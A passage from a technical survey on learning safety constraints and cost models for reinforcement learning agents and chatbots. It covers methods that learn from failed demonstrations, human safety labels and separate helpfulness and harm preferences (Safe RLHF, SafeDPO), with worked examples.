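One of Yue and colleagues' two algorithms explores to reduce this bound. The other also limits exploration to a set of policies that is sure to contain the best one, and it outperformed the other exploration strategies they tested. They bound the number of samples each algorithm needs, mainly for environments with finitely many states and actions. As with other ICRL methods, the agent may break the true constraint while it learns.

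The guarantee also concerns the whole set of cost functions that fit, and does not identify the true one. Every cost function in that set gives route C no extra cost, so the agent would treat C as permitted however thoroughly it explored. By contrast, the Bayesian learner with a prior of 0.5 puts the chance that C is forbidden at 96%.

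## What do failed and unsafe demonstrations add?

In the three-route example, ten trips on route B left the learner unsure about route C, because nobody had much reason to take it. A single record of a traveler who took C and got a fine would settle the question. The learner could use this evidence without knowing the travelers' reward or how carefully they chose.

Safe demonstrations show safety only in the places that the demonstrators visited. They reveal little about harmful actions that also earn a poor reward, because demonstrators have reason to avoid those actions anyway. A failed demonstration can expose such an action, but its label usually covers the whole recording, including the many steps that did no harm.

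### Five steps and a spill

Suppose a person steers a robot that carries coffee from a counter to a table. The robot lifts the cup, turns around, crosses a rug, approaches the table and sets the cup down. Coffee spills at some point, and the person labels the trip a failure. If at least one of the five steps is forbidden, there are 31 possible sets of forbidden steps.

On a second trip, the robot does the same but goes around the rug, and no coffee spills. This success shows that four of the five steps are allowed, so crossing the rug must be the forbidden one. A success that shared only the first two steps with the failure would have left seven possible sets of forbidden steps, and one that shared none would have left all 31. To identify the forbidden steps, a learner therefore needs successes that closely resemble the failure.

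Even a close match can mislead if the learner's description of a step leaves out how full the cup is. Suppose the robot also crosses the rug safely with a half-full cup. The successes now make all five steps look safe, and no set of forbidden steps explains the spill. The learner can represent the real fault, crossing the rug with a full cup, only if the state includes the fill level. A dangerous step can also look safe by chance. If crossing the rug spills coffee one time in three, a successful run may include that step, so the learner has to compare how often each step occurs in failures and in successes.

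### Trying again near the failure

In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) considered a robot that sees only failed attempts. In their demonstrations, a person tried and failed to prop up a block and to toss a ball into a basket (IEEE Spectrum, *how robots can learn from your pathetic failures*). A standard method would fit a mixture of Gaussians to the recorded motions and have the robot move at the average velocity for its current position. Grollman and Billard replaced each bell-shaped distribution with a donut-shaped one, which makes the demonstrated velocity unlikely and velocities some distance from it likely. The robot then tried different motions until one worked.

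This strategy assumes that the person was nearly right. *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems* supports that assumption for a robot learning ping-pong. The robot learned faster from failed human attempts than from a random strategy, especially when the motion had many dimensions. It also became more reliable than any single demonstrator.

The assumption is less suitable for safety constraints. A throw that misses a basket may need only a small correction, but a trajectory that hits a wall will often still hit it after a small change. The robot also has to fail repeatedly before it succeeds, which is harmless when throwing a ball but not when driving a car.

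### Matching successes and moving away from failures

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, combined successful and failed demonstrations. They describe behavior by its totals of several features, such as the number of steps spent close to a person. Let $\tilde\mu_k^D$ be the average total of feature $k$ in the successes and $\tilde\mu_k^F$ its average total in the failures. The policy's own expected totals are $\mu_k^{\pi|D}$ from the successes' starting states and $\mu_k^{\pi|F}$ from the failures' starting states. The learner solves

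$$\max_{\pi,\theta,z}\; H(\pi)+\sum_k\theta_k z_k-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k\theta_k^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mu_k^{\pi|D}=\tilde\mu_k^D,\qquad \mu_k^{\pi|F}-\tilde\mu_k^F=z_k .$$

- $H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy, which keeps the policy from committing to more than the data require.
- The condition on $D$ makes the policy match the successes, as in ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL.
- $z_k$ is the gap between the policy and the failures on feature $k$.
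- $\theta_k$ is the weight on that gap, and the sum $\sum_k\theta_k z_k$ rewards the policy for being different from the failures.
- The last term keeps the weights from growing without limit. Here $\lambda$ is a constant that the designer sets, not a Lagrange multiplier.

The best weight for a given gap is $\theta_k=z_k/\lambda$. With this weight, the terms containing $\theta_k$ add up to $z_k^2/2\lambda$, so the objective rewards the squared distance from the failures. The learned reward gives feature $k$ the weight $w_k^D+w_k^F$. The algorithm gradually adjusts $w_k^D$ until the policy matches the successes, and it recomputes $w_k^F=z_k/\lambda$ in every round.

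Suppose each feature counts one kind of step the coffee robot takes. Once the policy matches the successful trip, it has the same counts as the failed trip for the four steps the two trips share, so $w_k^F$ is zero for all four. For crossing the rug, the gap between the counts is $-1$, so with $\lambda=0.5$ the failure adds a penalty of 2. The method can therefore learn from trips that went wrong in only one respect.

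However, a squared distance rewards differences in either direction. If an early policy crosses the rug twice per trip, the gap is $+1$ and the same formula adds 2 points for every crossing. Shiarlis and colleagues start with a large $\lambda$, so the failures hardly matter, and lower it in each round. They do this to prevent oscillation, but it also lets the policy come to resemble the successes before the failures start to push it away.

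They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle, on recordings from a real telepresence robot, and on a standard planning problem. In simulation, it generalized better than maximum causal entropy IRL when there were few successful demonstrations, and it needed little extra computation. It also did better on the real-robot data. But the method learns a reward, so its penalties may be too large or too small for a new task.

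*Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Li and Zhang) adds failed demonstrations to Bayesian IRL as linear constraints on the plausible rewards.

### A few failures and many unlabeled recordings

A company may have thousands of unlabeled driving recordings and a few dozen from accidents. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy from such data without rewards or further exploration. Maximizing the KL divergence between the policy's occupancy measure and that of the failures is not enough, because a policy could make this divergence infinite with a single kind of step that no failure contains.

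Jang and colleagues use subtraction instead. They assume that the unlabeled recordings mix a safe policy and an unsafe one, with a share $\alpha$ from the unsafe policy. If $d^U$, $d^N$ and $d^P$ are the occupancy measures of the unlabeled data, the unsafe policy and the safe policy, then

$$d^U=(1-\alpha)\,d^P+\alpha\,d^N,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d^P=\frac{d^U-\alpha\,d^N}{1-\alpha}.$$

The learner then clones the unlabeled data, giving each step the weight $d^P/d^U$. The table shows the calculation, ignoring discounting, for the coffee robot if half the unlabeled trips cross the rug and half go around it.

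| Step | Share in failures | Share in unlabeled data | Share after subtraction | Weight in cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four shared steps | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Cross the rug | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go around the rug | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |

The learner has to estimate $\alpha$, which is 0.5 in this example. Jang and colleagues use the smallest value of $d^U/d^N$ over the recorded steps, which is the most that the learner can subtract without making any share negative. Here the smallest ratio is $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$, so the estimate is correct. The estimate is exact if the failures contain some step that the safe policy never takes, and otherwise it is too high. In practice, a trained classifier supplies the ratios, so one badly estimated ratio could also distort the estimate of $\alpha$.

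If the labeled failures don't include some kind of accident, the method makes that accident more likely. Suppose $\alpha = 1/2$ and a few unlabeled trips go through a puddle, but none of the labeled failures do. Subtracting the labeled failures leaves the puddle's weight unchanged, and dividing by $1-\alpha$ then doubles it.

On five simulated tasks, SafeDICE had lower average costs and fewer violations than four alternatives, including plain cloning. It kept the reward high except on a button-pressing task, where the safe demonstrators had also earned relatively little. In a test with 50, 20, 10 and 5 labeled failures, its advantage grew as the number fell. These tests suited SafeDICE because the unlabeled data came from one safe policy and one unsafe policy, as the method assumes.

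### Costs between safe and unsafe

Real drivers don't divide so neatly into safe and unsafe. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, allow the unlabeled recordings to have any level of cost. They train a network $\tilde c(s,a)$, with outputs between 0 and 1, to give failures a higher total than unlabeled trips. If $C(\tau)$ is the discounted total for trajectory $\tau$, the modeled probability that failure $\tau_N$ costs more than unlabeled trip $\tau_U$ is

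$$P(\tau_N\succ\tau_U)=\frac{e^{C(\tau_N)}}{e^{C(\tau_N)}+e^{C(\tau_U)}} .$$

Training raises this probability for every pair, even though some unlabeled trips are as bad as the failures. The coffee robot example shows why this may do little harm. If the unlabeled trip goes around the rug, the four steps it shares with the failed trip cancel, and training raises only the cost of crossing the rug relative to going around it. If the unlabeled trip also crosses the rug, all the steps cancel and the pair has no effect.

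In continuous motion, two trajectories rarely contain exactly the same step. Burnwal and colleagues therefore add a contrastive loss, which gives steps from the same short stretch of a recording similar internal representations. Removing this loss made the policies less safe across their six tasks. However, the loss could also cause the method to treat harmless steps near unsafe ones as unsafe, such as turning around just before the rug.

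The policy then minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_U}\big[\log\pi(a|s)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[Q_{\tilde c}(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big],$$

where $D_U$ is the unlabeled data, $Q_{\tilde c}$ is the predicted long-run cost, and $\alpha$ now sets the strength of the penalty. The learner copies every unlabeled step with equal weight and relies on the penalty to steer it away from costly ones. The penalty grows when the policy's actions look more costly than the recorded ones. Since no budget appears in this formula, the method reduces cost without enforcing a particular limit.

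Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL outperformed the best alternative by a factor of nearly 2.8, averaged over six simulated tasks with speed limits and hazards. Its costs were comparable to those of a policy trained with the true rewards and costs. SafeDICE did about as well as plain cloning on most tasks, which they attribute to its assumption that there are two kinds of trajectory. When they varied the number of labeled failures from 5 to 50 on a task where a robot moves in circles, OSIL was always the best method but became less safe with fewer failures.

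A larger comparison in *DexDICE* (2026) also points to limited coverage as a weakness. SafeDICE exceeded the cost limit on 20 of 38 tasks because its labeled failures did not cover enough of the unsafe behavior. Three methods that had the true rewards and costs stayed within the limit on 30 to 35 tasks but earned noticeably less reward.

People can also grade failures instead of only marking them. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Papadimitriou and Brown in which a person might sort deliveries into three groups: clean deliveries, small spills and dropped cups. The learner looks for costs that make the better groups score higher by a set margin. The score includes the known reward, so the costs need to account only for preferences that the reward does not.

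### When earning more looks like a violation

Nobody has to label failures in ICSDICE, the method that Quan, Xu and Liu (2024) introduced in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*. The learner has a fixed dataset with known rewards, and it knows which trajectories came from the expert. It looks for occupancy measures that would earn more than hers:

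$$\mathfrak{D}=\big\{\rho^\pi:\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho^\pi}[r(s,a)]>\mathbb{E}_{\rho^{E}}[r(s,a)]\big\}.$$

If the expert earns as much reward as the constraint allows, any policy that earns more must break the constraint. For each such policy, the learner therefore assigns a positive cost to at least one state-action pair that the policy visits and the expert's demonstrations don't cover. It also favors sparse costs. When it searches for high-reward policies, it penalizes departures from the dataset to avoid policies that the data can't support.

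Suppose the coffee robot loses one point per second. The expert goes around the rug and takes 15 seconds, while some other trips cross the rug and take 12. Nobody recorded whether anything spilled on those trips. Crossing the rug scores 3 points higher than the expert's route, so the learner assigns a cost to crossing it.

Now suppose the rug is harmless and the expert goes around it out of habit. The data are the same, so the learner makes the same inference, which is now wrong. If the best permitted policy earns 3 points more than the expert, the learner will treat every permitted policy that beats her as a violation. More recordings of her habit would not correct the mistake.

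A designer could treat a policy as a violation only if it beats the expert by more than 3 points. Chou and colleagues used a similar margin for human drivers. This margin would allow the robot to cross the harmless rug, but it would also allow it to cross a dangerous one that saved the same 3 seconds. Labels on a few of the rug trips would help distinguish the two cases. They could also reveal harmful behavior that comparing rewards can't detect because it earns less than the expert, such as a slow route on which the robot often spills coffee.

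Luck can also make a safe trip look better than the expert's. The definition avoids this problem by comparing expected rewards, but a learner has to estimate those rewards from recordings, and with only a few it may mistake luck for a better policy.

Quan and colleagues report that ICSDICE recovered constraints more accurately than the methods they compared it with, but its policies often broke the constraint in the tests by Zhang and colleagues described earlier.

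### Where the failures come from

Deliberately causing accidents to collect training data would be unethical if anyone could get hurt. Jang and colleagues point to failures that people already record, such as black-box data from crashed vehicles and toxic replies that chatbot users report. These records omit harms that nobody noticed. For example, a user may report an insult but not a wrong medical dose that she believed was correct. Crash records can also contain private details about injured people, who may not have agreed to have this information used for training.

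Failures are safer to demonstrate in a simulator, and Shiarlis and colleagues note that even a non-expert can often demonstrate several kinds there. But the demonstrations will cover only the hazards that the simulator includes. Unlabeled data can also be dangerous to collect. Zhang and colleagues object to ICSDICE for this reason, because it needs data from policies that may break the constraint. Their own method instead generates its counterexamples with a learned model.

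Real failures may also look different from those in the experiments. The labeled failures for SafeDICE and OSIL came from policies that earned a high reward while breaking the constraint, but a car that crashes usually doesn't reach its destination. If the coffee robot stops after a spill so that someone can wipe the floor, the failed trips include a stop and the successful trips don't. A learner that compares failed and successful trips may penalize stopping as well as crossing the rug, although stopping was the right response.

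## How are cost models trained from human safety labels?

A person can teach a robot not to spill coffee on the rug by watching its trips and labeling what was unsafe, without having to demonstrate a spill. A classifier learns to predict these labels, and a constrained agent then trains with the classifier's output as its cost. The person labels the agent's new behavior, and the cycle repeats. Later sections cover labels on chatbot replies and people who stop an agent while it acts.

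### One judgment or a thousand

An "unsafe" label on a whole run doesn't show which step was unsafe. Labeling segments is a compromise between labeling whole runs and labeling every step. If one step in a run of 1,000 is unsafe, labeling ten segments of 100 steps each narrows the search to 100 steps.

A "safe" label on a whole run is much more informative, because it shows that all 1,000 steps were safe. Labels on whole runs therefore suit an agent that is already safe much of the time. If an agent does something unsafe in every run, every run is labeled "unsafe" and there is no safe run for comparison.

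### Two trips that differ in one step

A cost model can score a run as Anwar and colleagues' network does, by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are safe:

$$p(\tau)=\prod_t p(s_t,a_t).$$

Suppose a delivery robot makes two trips that are identical except that it crosses the street at the traffic light on the safe trip and in the middle of the block on the unsafe one. As with the coffee robot, the "safe" label pushes the probabilities of the shared steps toward 1, so only the probability of the mid-block crossing can bring the unsafe trip's product down to 0.

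Now suppose the robot speeds up before every mid-block crossing and at no other time. The unsafe trip's product then has two unknown factors and is zero if either factor is zero. Speeding up, crossing mid-block or both could be unsafe, and more trips of the same kind won't show which. A slow mid-block crossing would help. If the person labels it safe, speeding up is unsafe. If she labels it unsafe, crossing mid-block is unsafe, and speeding up may or may not be. If crossing is dangerous only at speed, the state has to include the speed, like the fill level of the coffee cup.

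### Giving every step its segment's label

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) starts from the same product. In its method, RLSF, every state-action pair has a cost of 0 or 1, and the designer knows the budget. The labeler watches a whole run, then marks each segment as unsafe if it contains any unsafe step. Chirra et al. expect people to apply this rule more consistently than one based on the number of unsafe steps or an overall impression.

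Training directly on the product of the per-step safety probabilities doesn't work for long segments. If an untrained network gives each of 500 steps a 0.5 probability of being safe, the product is about $10^{-151}$. The network already predicts with near certainty that the segment is unsafe, so an "unsafe" label hardly changes its weights. In a test by Chirra and colleagues, the gradients quickly vanished or exploded.

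They therefore use a surrogate loss, which gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps:

$$L=-\sum_{\text{safe segments}}\sum_t \log p(s_t,a_t)\;-\sum_{\text{unsafe segments}}\sum_t \log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

The best value of $p(s,a)$ is the fraction of the step's appearances that are in safe segments. A step's cost is 1 if this fraction is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

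Suppose the delivery robot makes ten trips, eight with an unsafe mid-block crossing and two with a safe crossing at the light. The mid-block crossing never appears in a safe trip, so its share is 0 and its cost is correctly 1. But the robot leaves the depot on all ten trips, and only two are safe, so that step has a share of 0.2 and also a cost of 1. The original product would have given it a cost of 0 after a single safe trip, but the surrogate keeps its cost at 1 until safe trips make up at least half the total. After ten more trips, all safe, its share is 12 out of 20 and its cost drops to 0.

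If the labels are accurate, these errors never put the learned cost below the true cost, because an unsafe step cannot appear in a safe segment. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the budget under the learned cost is also within it under the true cost if the labels cover every state-action pair. This result holds only approximately for a neural network trained on limited data.

In the RLSF experiments on simulated robots and driving, a script that knew the true cost provided the labels in place of a human. The table compares RLSF's average over six runs, using the learned cost, with the best run of a standard algorithm that had the true cost.

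| Task | Steps per label | Labels | Reward, learned / true cost | Violations, learned / true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot circling between two boundaries | 500 | 890 | 36.4 / 45.3 | 1.9% / 0.4% of steps |
| Car circling between two boundaries | 500 | 1,063 | 9.4 / 14.3 | 0.5% / 0.8% of steps |
| Walker with a speed limit | 1,000 | 4,170 | 2,783 / 2,947 | 0.05% / 0.16% of steps |
| Point robot reaching a goal among obstacles | 1 | 7.9 million | 24.7 / 26.2 | Cost of 35.1 / 34.2, budget 40 |
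| Point robot pushing a block among obstacles | 1 | 6.4 million | 2.7 / 6.0 | Cost of 30.5 / 26.1, budget 35 |

On the first three tasks, one label per run was enough to learn fairly safe behavior. The obstacle tasks needed a label on every step, because contact with an obstacle is too brief to stand out in a longer segment. At one second per label, 7.9 million labels would take about 2,200 hours, so these results are weak evidence of what a human labeler could achieve. The driving tasks also needed a label on every step, because an untrained driver is so unsafe that nearly every longer segment would get the same label.

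The cost that Chirra and colleagues learned with the point robot also worked for training a four-legged robot, without new labels. On the circling task, the four-legged robot broke the constraint in 0.2% of steps, compared with 0.6% when it trained with the true cost, but its reward was 2.0 instead of 2.7. The cost model's inputs didn't include the robot's own speed and acceleration, so the result fits Qadri and colleagues' suggestion that constraints carry over better when they don't depend on features tied to the dynamics.

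### When nobody can state the limit

RLSF needs a known budget, but people can't always give one. A passenger may accept a few seconds of speeding and object to half a minute without being able to say where her limit lies. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) uses labels that record only whether a run has crossed the limit so far. Once it has, the run remains a violation whatever the agent does later.

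A recurrent network keeps a summary of the run so far and uses it to predict the probability that the run is still acceptable. Each step $t$ multiplies this probability by a factor $u_t$ between 0 and 1, and the cost of the step is $-\log u_t$. If the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.49, then $u_t=0.5$ and the cost is about 0.69. A step that leaves the probability unchanged has zero cost.

The designer chooses the share $d$ of runs that should be acceptable, and this determines the budget:

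$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t -\log u_t\Big]\le -\log d \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\prod_t u_t\Big]\ge d .$$

For $d=0.9$, the budget is 0.105. The condition on the left is stricter than necessary. If 95% of runs have a predicted probability of 1 and the other 5% have 0.01, the average probability is 0.95, which is above $d$, but the average cost is 0.23, more than twice the budget.

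The learned costs depend on the hidden limit. If the labeler tolerates 25 seconds of speeding, the network should assign most of the cost around the 26th second, although that second is no more harmful than the first. In the experiments, the costs did usually peak near the point where a run crossed its limit. Low and colleagues therefore treat the costs as signals for training a policy, not as estimates of the harm in each step. A designer who later wants a limit of 50 seconds will need new labels.

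TraCeS was tested on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden cost limit of 25, again mostly with scripted labels. Policies trained with TraCeS had an average cost below the limit on all 12, while policies trained with a simpler network that estimated the costs and the limit separately exceeded it on seven. With only 1,000 labeled runs per task, the TraCeS policies still stayed below the limit on all 12, and the simpler network's policies exceeded it on ten.

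The count of 1,000 runs understates the labeling effort, because each run had a label every 5 or 20 steps and the network had already trained on labeled runs outside that count. Some individual policies were also unsafe. On one circling task, eight policies had an average cost of 22.1 with a standard deviation of 17.7, so at least one must have exceeded 25. With 5,000 runs that each had a single label at the end, the average cost exceeded the limit on two of four tasks, reaching 50.8 for a running robot.

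In a small study with real human labels, an annotator watched the running robot and marked whether it fell within 150 steps, giving 100 labels for each of three training runs. In the final test, the robot stayed upright in 20 of 30 attempts with TraCeS, 15 with RLSF and 10 with the simpler network. This suggests that a model can learn something from 100 human labels, but the difference between 20 and 15 could easily be due to chance.

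### Labels for a policy that keeps changing

A cost model learns from states that earlier policies visited, but each new policy may visit different ones. If the model underestimates the cost of these new states, the agent visits them, people label what it does, and the labels correct the error, although the agent may do harm in the meantime. If the model overestimates the cost, the agent stays away, so nobody labels the behavior that would show the mistake. For example, the delivery robot that is penalized for leaving the depot might stay inside.

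Chirra and colleagues suggest that this feedback loop is one reason RLSF became too cautious when it kept only the labels from about the last two rounds. The other reason they suggest is that the model forgets what it learned from the discarded labels. Both RLSF and TraCeS therefore train on old labels along with new ones.

RLSF groups similar states and asks for labels when a run contains enough states from groups that nobody has labeled. As the policy stabilizes, fewer runs qualify, so requests decline without a fixed schedule. In one comparison, this rule used about 1,950 queries and led to better results than four alternatives with 2,000 each, including random choice. TraCeS instead selects runs whose predicted total cost is most uncertain relative to its size. With 1,000 labeled runs, this method kept average costs within the limit on all 12 tasks, while random selection exceeded the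 limit on two.

### Asking only where the answer is open

RLSF and TraCeS learn from unsafe runs that have already happened. An agent that must stay safe throughout training has to find the boundary without crossing it, which is hard with yes-or-no labels. Suppose a cleaning robot learns that it is safe at 50 cm and at 40 cm from a staircase. The boundary could be anywhere closer than 40 cm. If a person instead gave safety scores of 30 and 20 for these distances, and the score is known to change linearly with distance, these two safe observations would be enough to place the boundary at 20 cm, where the score reaches zero.

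This is the difficulty that Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, set out to handle. They prefer yes-or-no labels anyway, because such labels are more natural for people to give. Their algorithm, SABRE, keeps every candidate safety rule that agrees with the labels so far, and allows only policies that are safe under all of them. It then repeats three steps:

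1. Among the allowed policies, find one that often reaches states where the remaining rules disagree about some action.
2. Run this policy for several episodes.
3. Between episodes, ask a person about the disputed actions in the states the agent saw, and discard every rule that her answers contradict.

The person can judge an action the agent has never taken. The robot can stop 40 cm from the stairs and ask whether moving forward would be safe, so it learns that the move is unsafe without falling. Finally, SABRE looks for the allowed policy that earns the most reward.

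Bennett and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the agent never takes an unsafe action, even during training, and its final policy is probably close to the best safe one. If the final policy may fall short of the best safe one by at most $\epsilon$, the bound on the number of episodes grows at least in proportion to $1/\epsilon$, but the bound on the number of labels grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore multiplies the bound on episodes by at least 100 but only about triples the bound on labels.

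In a small simulated task with five steps per episode, SABRE took no unsafe actions over 7,000 episodes and learned a nearly optimal policy. It requested safety labels for only 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. Bennett and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The guarantee depends on conditions that are hard to meet elsewhere: the true rule must be among the candidates, every label must be correct, and the agent must start with a policy known to be safe, such as standing still.

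### Judging behavior that never happened

Unsafe examples are rare in ordinary behavior. If one step in 1,000 is unsafe, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 99.9% of the time. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, generate more unsafe examples by having people judge imagined behavior. In their method, ReQueST, a network first learns to predict how the environment responds to actions. The learner then uses this network as a simulator to produce four kinds of trajectories for people to label:

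- ones that several copies of the reward model disagree about
- ones with a high predicted reward, to reveal behavior that the model wrongly rates as good
- ones with a low predicted reward, which add unsafe examples
- ones that differ most from the trajectories already labeled

A person labels each step of a trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral. The search for useful trajectories could produce scenes that make no sense to her, so the learner also favors trajectories that are likely under its simulator.

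Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users. In a two-dimensional navigation task, it learned to recognize all the unsafe states, and the final agent never entered one. The comparison methods learned to recognize none of them, and their agents failed 75% of the time. However, the data for the environment model came from random actions, which would be dangerous to take on a real machine.

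*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the random actions and the simulated users with human contractors. The agent saw a three-dimensional arena through a camera and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena.

Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to avoid the edge, which provided data for the environment model. They spent another 10 hours labeling short clips generated by this model. For each clip, they drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and fell below zero near the edge. Because these labels are numeric, they can show danger increasing before the agent reaches the edge. The reward also included a hand-written bonus for eating apples.

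The agent ate two of the three apples on average. Training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard reinforcement learning agent, and most of those falls were contractors' mistakes while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the contractors' unsafe runs from the data and repeated the training and labeling, the final agent was about as safe as before. People could therefore teach the agent to avoid the edge without training the environment model on real falls.

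In both studies, ReQueST learns a reward rather than a separate cost with a budget, so enough reward elsewhere can outweigh the penalty for an unsafe step. A designer could avoid this trade-off by using the classifier's "unsafe" probability as a cost in a CMDP.

### When labelers disagree

Suppose 45% of labelers think a robot that passes within a meter of a pedestrian is unsafe, and the other 55% think it is safe. With one label per step, RLSF gives this action a safe share of 0.55 and a cost of 0, so the agent can repeat it without limit. If a few labelers switch to unsafe, the cost jumps to 1. SABRE handles disagreement worse, because no candidate rule can fit two opposite answers about the same action.

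Low and colleagues tested TraCeS using 1,000 labeled runs, with some of the labels flipped at random. They describe the method as robust to moderate noise. Results on three of the four tasks support this, with average costs below the limit of 25 when 5% or 10% of the labels were flipped. On the fourth task, which involved a hopping robot, the average cost rose from 18 with no labels flipped to 34 with 5% flipped and 49 with 20% flipped.

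Random errors are also easier to handle than real disagreement, because they tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. If 45% of people consistently object to close passes, collecting more labels will only make the estimate of that share more precise. The human studies described here did not test this, because TraCeS had a single annotator and ReQueST used one contractor per round of labeling.

The same 45% could arise if everyone agrees that close passes are unsafe near children and fine near adults, and 45% of the clips show children. In that case, the designer should add the pedestrian's age to the state. If people disagree about the same clip, she has to decide whose tolerance the robot should follow.

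## How are cost models of harm trained for language models?

Suppose a chatbot user asks how to open a locked car without the key. One reply explains how to force the lock, and another suggests calling a locksmith. The first reply is more useful to an owner who has lost her keys, but also to a thief. An annotator asked only which reply is better has to weigh help against harm, and her answer doesn't show how she weighed them. A second annotator might agree with her about how helpful and how harmful each reply is and still choose the other one.

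Developers often train chatbots on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then fine-tune the language model to earn a high predicted reward. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately, which let them treat helpfulness as a reward and harm as a cost to keep within a limit.

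### Two questions about every pair

Dai and colleagues followed the annotation scheme of *BeaverTails* (2023). Annotators first label each reply, marking it harmless only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation, financial crime and self-harm. They then rank two replies to the same prompt by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness.

Annotators agreed with each other on 69.0% of the helpfulness rankings and 66.5% of the safety rankings, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. The gain is modest, and random choices would already agree half the time. The difference was clearer in spot checks, where the researchers agreed with at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the overall preferences.

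### The loss for one pair

The reward model learns only from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the harmful-or-harmless labels together. It is a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single score $C(y)$ for a reply $y$ to a given prompt. If $y_1$ is the more harmful reply of a pair and $y_2$ the less harmful one, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big),$$

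where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the sign $s$ is $+1$ for a reply labeled harmful and $-1$ for one labeled harmless. The first term is small when the more harmful reply has the higher score. The other two are small when harmful replies score above zero and harmless ones below.

Suppose the annotator labels the lock-forcing reply harmful and the locksmith reply harmless. The table gives the loss for three invented pairs of scores.

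| Score for forcing the lock | Score for the locksmith | Ranking term | Label term, forcing the lock | Label term, locksmith | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.313 | 0.974 | 1.761 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.127 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.753 |
| −2 | −2.5 | 0.474 | 2.127 | 0.079 | 2.680 |

The ranking term is the same in the first and last rows because it depends only on the difference between the scores. Rankings alone would therefore leave the zero point arbitrary. The labels make zero the border between harmless and harmful, and a score of 1 means a 73% predicted chance that an annotator would call the reply harmful.

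The rankings matter too, because they distinguish replies with the same label. When Dai and colleagues used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less.

### Three rounds of training

Ideally, no reply would have a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues could not guarantee this for every possible reply, so they limited the average cost instead, using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that often gave harmful replies. In each of three rounds, they collected new replies and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the chatbot. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, because the chatbot already answered most of the old ones safely.

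The share of replies that annotators called harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters put the final chatbot 364 Elo points above the original for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced the two goals as well as the adjustable multiplier. However, the original chatbot was easy to improve because about half its replies were harmful, and the method covered only single questions, not longer conversations.

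The later *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) dataset is larger. It has 265,000 question-answer pairs, labeled for severity and for 19 kinds of harm, and 166,800 preference entries. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended the approach to models that take images as well as text. It uses separate preferences for helpfulness and safety, and reports a better balance between the two than methods trained on a single preference.

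HC-RLHF, a 2025 method, replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). That paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost as the model generates a reply.

### Training without a cost model

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the chatbot, which takes a lot of memory and computation. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the reward model by training the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. It raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen reference model. An early version with a safety constraint, *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), still needed reward and cost models to construct its preferences.

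Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, removed both. They start from a hard constraint, under which the ideal chatbot would give a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

if the reply is safe, and zero otherwise. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ controls how closely the chatbot stays to it. This resembles the exponential model of demonstrators under a hard constraint.

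SafeDPO aims for this policy by editing the helpfulness preferences:

- If the preferred reply is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred reply is unsafe and the other is safe, the two switch places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is deleted.

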